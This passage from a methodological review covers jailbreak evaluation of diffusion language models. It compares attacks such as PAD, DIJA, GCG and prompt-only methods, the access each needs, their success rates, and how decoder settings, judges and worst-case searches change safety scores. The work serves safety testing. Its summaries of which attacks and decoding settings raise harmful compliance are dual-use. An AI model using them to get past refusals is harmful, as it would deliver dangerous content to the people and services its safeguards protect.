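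Even with a larger sample, the trial couldn't show how much the attack raised the score, because He and colleagues give no score for the same ten requests sent without it. They also couldn't know the number of steps, the block length or the remasking rule, and Google could change any of these without telling them. The result therefore applies to an unknown configuration at one point in time. The trial is evidence that a closed service can be vulnerable to prompts alone, but it doesn't show whether decoding settings affect that vulnerability.

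### How much access an attack needs

Researchers disagree about what to call attacks that work only on diffusion models. He and colleagues class PAD and DIJA as white-box, meaning the attacker needs access to the model's parameters or its internal generation process. Their black-box attacker has no access to the decoding process. Li and colleagues call the attacker "partial white-box" if the attack needs the model's word scores or control of the initial row of tokens. They put DIJA and GCG in this group.

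The labels "black-box" and "partial white-box" don't work well for deciding how much a score should count. A Mercury customer who changes the temperature doesn't fit the black-box definition, because they have influenced the decoding process, but they have no more access than any other customer. The "partial white-box" group is too broad because it includes both GCG, which needs the weights to search for its prompts, and DIJA, which needs only control of the row. Listing the access each attack needs makes it easier to see who could use it.

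| Access needed | Attacks | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Plain requests, PAIR, ReNeLLM, requests inside a harmless task | Every user |
| Changing exposed settings | The same attacks, at the least safe setting on offer | Customers of services like Mercury |
| Writing part of the reply in advance | DIJA | Anyone who runs the model, and infilling customers to a limited extent |
| Using the network's predictions between steps | PAD | Anyone who runs the model |
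| The weights | GCG, retraining | Anyone with an open model |

Prompt-only scores should count in full for a closed service, but DIJA's near-total success on LLaDA in some tests should count for little. For an open model, all the results count. GCG falls between the two because it produces a prompt, which an attacker could find on an open model and then try on a closed one.

Attacks that need more access aren't always more effective. On HarmBench, He and colleagues got harmful replies from LLaDA for 78% of requests by placing them inside harmless tasks, which takes only a prompt, and for 55% with DIJA, which needs access to the masked row. On Dream, the prompt-only attack got harmful replies for 14% of requests and DIJA for 58%. Denying users access to the masked row would therefore protect a service built on Dream much more than one built on LLaDA.

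### Decoders that change after the evaluation

An operator can make a model less safe without intending any harm. *RES* (Pynadath, Perez-Nieves and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster sampler for DiffusionGemma that needs no retraining. The sampler commits the opening of a block once enough of it is finished, and continues to revise the rest. It raised output from 19.3 to 25.5 tokens per pass, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 80.7% to 78.8%. *One Block Ahead* (2026) proposes another change to the same model's sampler.

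Many operators would accept losing two points of accuracy for a third more tokens per pass, but accuracy is a poor guide to refusals. Lengthening LLaDA's replies from 256 to 512 tokens hardly changed its school mathematics score in Nie and colleagues' tests, but more than doubled its compliance with plain harmful requests in Hazimeh and colleagues' tests. The two tests differed in other settings, but an operator who checked only mathematics could easily have missed a change of this size.

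Pynadath and colleagues also measured how often DiffusionGemma changes a word after first accepting it. Under the default entropy bound of 0.1, which limits how much uncertainty the decoder accepts in one step, 97% to 99% of accepted positions never changed. The default decoder therefore behaves much like LLaDA's, where a bad early word stays in the reply. Operators can loosen the bound to gain speed, which makes revisions common. As the researchers loosened it, accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 73% to 20% with revisions blocked, but stayed near 70% with revisions allowed. Revisions could likewise have little effect on refusals at the default setting but be essential to them at faster settings.

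DiffusionGemma can also write left to right, like an autoregressive model. Google DeepMind suggests that operators could choose a mode for each request based on its difficulty and how quickly the user needs an answer. Two people who send the same harmful request could then get replies from different decoders.

The published safety information doesn't specify which sampler settings were tested. In the model card, Google reports capability scores for the recommended sampler. For safety, it reports "minimal policy violations" in tests without safety filters, but gives no figures and doesn't name the sampler. It also mentions results "across all model sizes", although DiffusionGemma comes in only one size, so Google may have adapted the passage from the card for the wider Gemma 4 family. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists the sampler settings behind the benchmark scores on its *DiffusionGemma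 26B A4B IT* page and tells developers to do additional testing for their own use. A developer who changes the sampler and skips that testing may be running a configuration that nobody has checked for safety.

### Whether provider-only settings need worst-case tests

There is a good case for testing a closed service only as the provider runs it. A worst-case score over every step count would include settings that attackers can't reach, so it would not describe the product people use. It could also make a careful provider look worse than one that tested a narrower range. Testing also takes time and money that the provider might better spend on attacks users can carry out.

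The main counterargument is that the provider's configuration may change. The provider could adopt a faster sampler, a new default or a different decoding mode months after the evaluation. Outsiders can't see the change, so they have no reason to ask for a new score.

Users may also influence a setting they can't change directly. For example, Google says that DiffusionGemma needs fewer steps on simpler prompts, so someone who controls only the prompt can affect how many steps run. A test with a fixed number of steps would miss this, so testers should use the deployed service's stopping rule.

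A provider that fixes its configuration and repeats the safety tests before every change has little need for a worst-case search, but one that wants to adjust the decoder freely should test the whole range of settings it may use, including any faster modes it might switch to when demand is high. A detector such as ReFuse, which decides before decoding starts, could reduce this testing, because the provider would have to remeasure the detector's miss rate only when the reply length changed.

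## How to report a safety score and search for its worst case

A provider that tests a range of settings has to report results that outsiders can compare with those of other models. Published scores are hard to compare even when the model and attack are the same. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, ran PAD and DIJA on LLaDA-8B-Instruct as a baseline for SADDER, a defence that steers the network's predictions away from a set of unsafe examples. The table compares their undefended scores with those from three earlier studies of the same model.

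| Study | PAD | DIJA | Requests | Judge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 93.65% | 98.65% | AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini | 64 steps, 128 tokens in one block, temperature 0.5, low-confidence remasking |
| Hazimeh and colleagues | 67.22% | 97.14% | HarmBench | WildGuard | 128 steps, 256 tokens in one block, temperature 0, random remasking |
| Lee and colleagues | – | 86.4% | HarmBench | Average of Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-20B | 128 steps, 128 tokens in blocks of 32 |
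| Yusuf and colleagues | 58.7% | 78.7% | HarmBench | HarmBench's classifier | 128 steps |
| Yusuf and colleagues, same replies | 75.7% | 82.0% | HarmBench | Llama Guard | 128 steps |

The PAD scores span 35 points and the DIJA scores span 20. Two other studies that used HarmBench requests reported DIJA scores of 55% (He and colleagues) and 40.50% (Wang and colleagues). Including them widens the DIJA range to 58 points.

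Almost everything differs between studies, so nobody can tell how much of the spread in safety scores comes from the decoder. Li and colleagues left guidance off, while Hazimeh and colleagues set its strength to 0.5. Both teams decoded two tokens per step, one of the few things they had in common. The attacks also differed. DIJA needs a second language model to write its prompts, and Li's team used GPT-4o-mini. Hazimeh's team used Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, and allowed up to ten attempts per request.

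A further test by Li and colleagues suggests that the requests and the judge could account for most of the gap in PAD scores. When they switched to HarmBench requests and HarmBench's classifier, PAD's score on LLaDA fell from 93.65% to 50.37%. Yusuf and colleagues got 58.7% with the same source of requests and the same kind of judge. The eight-point difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

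The two studies disagree in the same comparison on Dream, where PAD scored 0.00% on HarmBench for Li and colleagues and 51.7% for Yusuf and colleagues. Using the same requests and judge is therefore not enough to make two studies agree, and the cause of this gap is unknown.

### Scoring the same replies with different judges

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with those of Llama Guard 3 and human raters. The raters read 200 replies from each dataset, and the two automated judges scored the larger sets.

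| Model and attack | Llama Guard 3 | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, WildJailbreak | 7.75% | 22.50% | 23.95% |
| LLaDA, PAD | 86.54% | 91.50% | 93.65% |
| Dream, WildJailbreak | 0.40% | 2.00% | 3.30% |
| Dream, PAD | 70.38% | 90.00% | 99.23% |

On WildJailbreak, human judges counted 45 successful attacks in 200 replies from LLaDA, a share with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 29%. GPT-4o-mini's score is inside that interval and Llama Guard's is far below it, so the choice of judge alone could make LLaDA look three times safer. GPT-4o-mini can also be inaccurate, as on Dream under PAD, where its score of 99.23% is above the human score's interval of 85% to 93%.

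The human raters and GPT-4o-mini also used different criteria. The raters decided whether the model had tried to refuse, while GPT-4o-mini decided whether the reply contained harmful detail. The raters would count a garbled reply as a successful attack, but GPT-4o-mini would count it as safe. The two agree well on LLaDA at its default settings, but they could agree less at settings that damage the text.

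Llama Guard doesn't always flag the fewest replies as harmful. In tests by Yusuf and colleagues, it flagged more of LLaDA's PAD replies than HarmBench's classifier did. Both judges read the complete reply, including the text the attacker had planted, which may have affected their verdicts.

Averaging two judges' scores hides such disagreements. Lee and colleagues report that DIJA succeeded 36.0% of the time against Dream with their defence, averaged over both judges. In a separate analysis that used only Llama Guard 4, it succeeded 59.3% of the time. If the two runs match, the other judge must have given about 13%. However, they also report 59.3% for LLaDA in another analysis, so one of the two figures may be mislabelled. A tester who uses two judges should publish both scores.

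If people read a sample of the replies, a tester can correct the judge's score. Let $t$ be the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, and $q$ the score it reports. The true share of harmful replies is then

$$
p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}
$$

With $q = 20\%$, $t = 90\%$ and $f = 5\%$, the corrected score is 17.6%. If a judge flagged a third of the harmful replies and none of the harmless ones, a true rate of 22.5% would be measured as 7.5%, close to the rate Llama Guard 3 gave for LLaDA on WildJailbreak.

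The correction assumes the judge makes the same errors at every setting. This is doubtful for diffusion models, because fewer steps or a shorter reply can change how the text reads. The human sample should therefore include replies from each configuration the tester wants to compare.

### Recording the configuration

HarmBench set a precedent for autoregressive models in 2024 by fixing the number of tokens that every model generates, because changing that number alone changed the measured attack success rate.

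Developers would find it harder to agree on a single standard configuration for diffusion models. LLaDA's remasking rules, for example, don't apply to DiffusionGemma, which has no masks and stops when its predictions settle. Developers could still agree on a reference configuration for each model family and publish a score for it alongside the score for their recommended settings.

Either way, a reader needs enough detail to run the test again:

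- the exact model version and the system prompt
- the reply length, block length, number of steps, remasking rule, temperature and guidance strength
- for a threshold decoder, the threshold and what the decoder does when no prediction reaches it
- any rule for revising committed text or stopping early
- the attack's helper model, the number of attempts per request, and the settings at which the attack was tuned
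- the judge's version and instructions, and whether it reads text that the attacker planted

The system prompt belongs on the list because a safety reminder can lower attack success in one study and raise it in another. Li and colleagues found that a reminder lowered LLaDA's average attack success from 47.1% to 30.4%. Lee and colleagues found that a similar reminder raised it from 41.4% to 50.7% on JailbreakBench, mostly because an attack that adds a fixed string to the prompt became almost twice as effective.

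Papers should report decoding settings with each result, not just once for the whole paper, because the settings can differ between experiments. Li and colleagues used 128 steps at temperature 0 to examine the network's word probabilities, but 64 steps at temperature 0.5 to measure attack success.

Testers should also publish both the number of steps the operator sets and the number the decoder runs, because the two may differ. Yusuf and colleagues set 128 steps, but the network ran an average of 116.0 times per reply under PAD and 91.7 times under DIJA, probably because the attacks had already filled some positions and left fewer to denoise.

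Testers also need a rule for counting replies that can't be judged. Hazimeh and colleagues left out invalid replies and those WildGuard could not classify. Suppose that 20 of 100 replies are harmful, 60 are refusals and 20 are too garbled to judge. The attack success rate is 20% if the tester keeps the garbled replies in the total and 25% if the tester drops them. If testers dropped them, settings that garble more text would be scored on fewer replies. Testers can avoid this by keeping every reply in the total and listing the unjudged ones separately.

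### Three scores for a range of settings

Once a tester has run the same requests under several configurations, there are three useful ways to add up the results. Let $y_{i,c}$ be 1 if the judge finds that the model complied with request $i$ under configuration $c$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ requests, a set of configurations $\mathcal{C}$ and a default $c_0$:

$$
\text{default} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} y_{i,c_0}, \qquad
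\text{worst single} = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} y_{i,c}, \qquad
\text{worst per request} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} y_{i,c}
$$

The default score describes the model as most people will run it, and the other two serve operators and attackers respectively.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 requests under two configurations, a default with 128 steps and a faster one with 32, and complies with 20 requests under each. The worst case per request counts every request the model complies with under at least one configuration. It is 20% if the same 20 requests appear in both sets and 40% if there is no overlap. If the model complies with 8 requests under both configurations and 12 more under each one alone, the worst case is 32%.

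Each score of 20% comes from 20 successes in 100 requests, so its 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%. The equal scores also don't show that the two configurations are equally safe. Twenty-four requests had different outcomes under the two configurations, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{24}/100$, or 4.9 points, and the true rates could differ by nearly 10 points in either direction. With 1,000 requests and the same pattern of outcomes, that margin would shrink to about 3 points.

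As a control for the extra attempt, the tester draws a second reply to every request at the default, at a temperature above 0. Suppose that 30 requests succeed at least once in the two default attempts. The results would look like this:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Default configuration, one attempt | 20% (interval 13% to 29%) |
| Worst single configuration, one attempt | 20% |
| Worst per request, one attempt at each of two configurations | 32% |
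| Control, two attempts at the default | 30% |

The faster configuration produced harmful responses to barely more requests than a second attempt at the default would have. Comparing it with a second attempt also accounts for most of the judge's false alarms, because in both cases the judge scores two responses and could wrongly flag either one.

A safety score measured only at the default configuration can miss much higher compliance at other settings. When Hazimeh and colleagues ran a grid of eight configurations on undefended LLaDA, the model complied with 13.89% of plain harmful requests at their main configuration and 43.33%, about three times as many, at the worst of the eight. The two intervals, 10% to 20% and 36% to 51%, don't overlap.

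The worst case per request is unknown for this grid. It must be at least 43.33%, and it could be as high as 100% because the eight scores add up to more than that. Publishing the outcome of each request under each configuration would settle it and let other researchers compare configurations request by request. A file of zeros and ones, with no harmful text, would be enough.

### Checking that the text still makes sense

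When Yusuf and colleagues tested DiffuGuard against DIJA, they saw that broken text can be mistaken for safe output. They measured perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to another language model. Broken text has higher perplexity than fluent text.

| Model under DIJA | HarmBench's classifier | Llama Guard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, no defence | 78.7% | 82.0% | 9.3 |
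| LLaDA, DiffuGuard | 42.7% | 81.7% | 255 |
| Dream, no defence | 82.0% | 80.7% | 11.4 |
| Dream, DiffuGuard | 33.3% | 84.0% | 537 |

DiffuGuard more than halved Dream's attack success rate as measured by HarmBench's classifier, but Llama Guard's measurements showed no improvement, and the perplexity suggests that much of the text no longer read like English. Llama Guard may have been flagging dangerous words in damaged sentences, in which case the replies were probably little use to an attacker. But calling the defended model safer based on HarmBench's classifier alone would be misleading, because the model hadn't learnt to refuse. When the team limited DiffuGuard's repairs to text the model had written itself, LLaDA's perplexity fell to 41.8 and its attack success rate on HarmBench's classifier rose to 70.7%.

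A decoder with too few steps can damage text. A capability check at each setting would catch some of the damage, but the usual check uses harmless prompts and can miss it. Yusuf and colleagues also applied a steering defence to the original LLaDA and had it continue passages likely to turn toxic. The share of unsafe continuations fell from 38.6% to 22.4%. Perplexity rose only from 17.5 to 21.6 on harmless prompts, but from 21.1 to 225 on harmful ones. Too few decoding steps can damage text in much the same way as this defence did, so testers should also measure the quality of replies to harmful requests.

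Sorting the replies into refusals, harmful answers and everything else also helps. Suppose that at the default setting a model refuses 75 of 100 harmful requests, answers 20 and writes nonsense for 5. At a faster setting it refuses 40, answers 8 and writes nonsense for 52. Attack success has fallen from 20% to 8%, but the model now refuses about half as often. An attacker who could clean up the text, perhaps by running the same prompts with more steps, might get far more than eight harmful answers.

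Dropping settings from a safety test because they score badly on capability would be a mistake. Nie and colleagues found that LLaDA's mathematics score fell to 12.9% with 512 tokens, low-confidence remasking and no blocks. The least safe configuration in Hazimeh and colleagues' grid also had 512 tokens and low-confidence remasking, and their default was a single block. The two tests used different numbers of steps, and possibly different block lengths, but a tester who had screened out settings with poor mathematics scores could well have discarded the one at which the model was most likely to help with harm.

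### Reporting refusals of harmless requests

A report should also give each configuration's refusal rate on harmless requests. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts for measuring this, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe.

These rates vary between studies as much as attack scores do. The table shows four measurements of how often undefended Dream refuses XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Study | How refusals were identified | Refusal rate |
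|---|---|---|
| Hazimeh and colleagues | WildGuard | 28.33% |
| Lee and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B | 33% |
| Yusuf and colleagues | Refusal phrase at the start of the reply | 44.9% |
| Yusuf and colleagues | WildGuard | 55.5% |

The first and last rows share a model, a benchmark and a judge but differ by 27 points. Hazimeh and colleagues used a random sample of 180 of the benchmark's prompts, which could explain a few points. The rest may come from the decoding settings or from the replies that each team excluded because they had no verdict.

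A phrase list measures refusals less reliably than a classifier when a defence changes how the model words them. With one version of SADDER, LLaDA refused 53.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts according to the phrase list and 97.5% according to WildGuard. The defence had mainly changed the opening words of the refusals, but someone using only the phrase list would conclude that it had nearly halved them.

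Reducing refusals of harmless prompts can also increase harmful replies to unsafe ones. The same version of SADDER cut Dream's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 55.5% to 17.9%, as measured by WildGuard, but the share of harmful replies to unsafe prompts rose from 0.0% to 6.9%. Reporting only the drop in refusals would hide this increase.

A report should give the attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmless requests from the same decoding configuration. The configuration with the highest attack success rate will often have a low refusal rate, because a more compliant model refuses fewer requests of every kind. Pairing the worst attack success rate from one configuration with the worst refusal rate from another would combine results that no single configuration produced.

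### Why the highest score is usually too high

Picking the worst configuration from a list introduces a bias. Each score is partly luck, and the configuration with the highest score is likely to be one that had bad luck. If $G$ configurations all have the same true rate $p$, and the tester runs each on its own $n$ requests, the highest score will on average be about

$$
p + e_G \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
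$$

where $e_G$ is the expected maximum of $G$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table shows the result when every configuration has a true rate of 20%.

| Configurations tested | Highest score, 100 requests each | Highest score, 1,000 requests each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.7% | 21.5% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 22.4% |
| 100 | 30.0% | 23.2% |

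A tester who runs 100 requests on each of 100 configurations could report a worst case of 30% for a model whose safety doesn't depend on the decoder. This bias comes from picking the highest score, and it is smaller when every configuration gets the same requests, because an unusually easy set then raises all the scores together. It disappears if the same requests succeed under every configuration.

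Picking the highest of eight scores can't explain the 43.33% that Hazimeh and colleagues found. If all eight of their configurations had a true rate of 14% and each was tested on 180 requests, the highest score would be about 18% on average.

The remedy is to run the selected configuration again and report the second score. If the claim concerns only the original requests, the second run can reuse them with new random draws, which removes the effect of chance in the first run's draws. A claim about harmful requests in general requires new requests too. A deterministic decoder gives the same outputs for the same requests, so the second run needs new ones.

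Yusuf and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tuned their defence, choosing its settings on 300 prompts and measuring its effect on 600 others. Picking the best-looking defence settings tends to overstate safety, whereas a worst-case search tends to understate it.

Repeated runs on the same requests don't capture all the uncertainty. Yusuf and colleagues ran PAD on LLaDA with three random seeds and report a standard deviation of 2.5 points around the 58.7%. That measures how much the score varies when the decoder samples again on the same 100 requests. A different 100 requests could easily have shifted it by 5 points, so for their main comparisons they resampled the prompts as well. One version of SADDER lowered PAD's attack success on Dream by 9.0 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 15.7. Most differences between neighbouring decoder settings are smaller than that, and a test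 of this size couldn't reliably detect them.

### The cost of a grid, and adaptive search

A full grid grows quickly as settings are added. Three reply lengths, three speeds, two block lengths and two remasking rules make 36 configurations, or 3,600 replies for 100 requests. Adding three temperatures and four guidance strengths raises the total to 432 configurations and 43,200 replies. A person who spent a minute on each reply would need 720 hours. The control doubles the number of replies, and the harmless requests add more.

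If the three reply lengths are 128, 256 and 512 tokens and the decoder runs at the same speeds for each, the 512-token replies account for 57% of the network passes. Leaving them out would save the most computing time, but on LLaDA it would also remove the least safe setting.

Since steps, block length and reply length depend on one another, a grid is easier to interpret if its axes are tokens per step and steps per block. Varying one setting at a time takes fewer runs but can miss combinations. For example, comparing the remasking rules on LLaDA only at 128 tokens would have missed the 12-point difference at 512.

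An adaptive search spends more of the budget on the configurations that look worst. With 36 configurations, a tester could proceed as follows.

1. Run all 36 on 25 requests, and keep the 12 with the highest attack success.
2. Run those 12 on 50 more requests, and keep the worst 4.
3. Run those 4 on 100 more requests, and pick the worst.
4. Run that configuration and the default on a fresh set of requests, and report those scores.

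The first three rounds take 1,900 replies, while running all 36 configurations on the same 175 requests would take 6,300. The search needs many requests, though, and JailbreakBench's 100 would not last beyond the second round.

The main risk is that the search drops the worst configuration early. Suppose 35 configurations have a true rate of 20% and one has 40%, with every request equally likely to succeed. The first round would drop the bad configuration about one time in 20, or nearly one time in four if its true rate were 30%. An adaptive search is therefore good at finding large problems, but a tester who needs to rule out small ones should use more requests in the first round.

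To find the worst case for each request, the tester can also try the configurations in random order and stop once one succeeds. A request that succeeds with 12 of the 36 configurations would take about three attempts instead of 36. Requests that the model always refuses still need all 36, so the savings are greatest for the least safe models. A person should read the reply that ended each search, because a single false alarm from the judge is enough to count a request as broken. However, this method doesn't give a fair score for any single configuration.

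Attacks such as PAD also need tuning at the settings under test. Retuning an attack for every configuration would multiply the compute required, but an adaptive search can retune only for the few configurations that reach the last round.

Testers can't prove with either method that they have found the worst case. A confidence threshold can take any value between 0 and 1, and a grid that tests 0.7 and 0.9 gives no score for 0.8. Testers should describe the result as the worst configuration found and list every configuration they tried, including those an adaptive search dropped.
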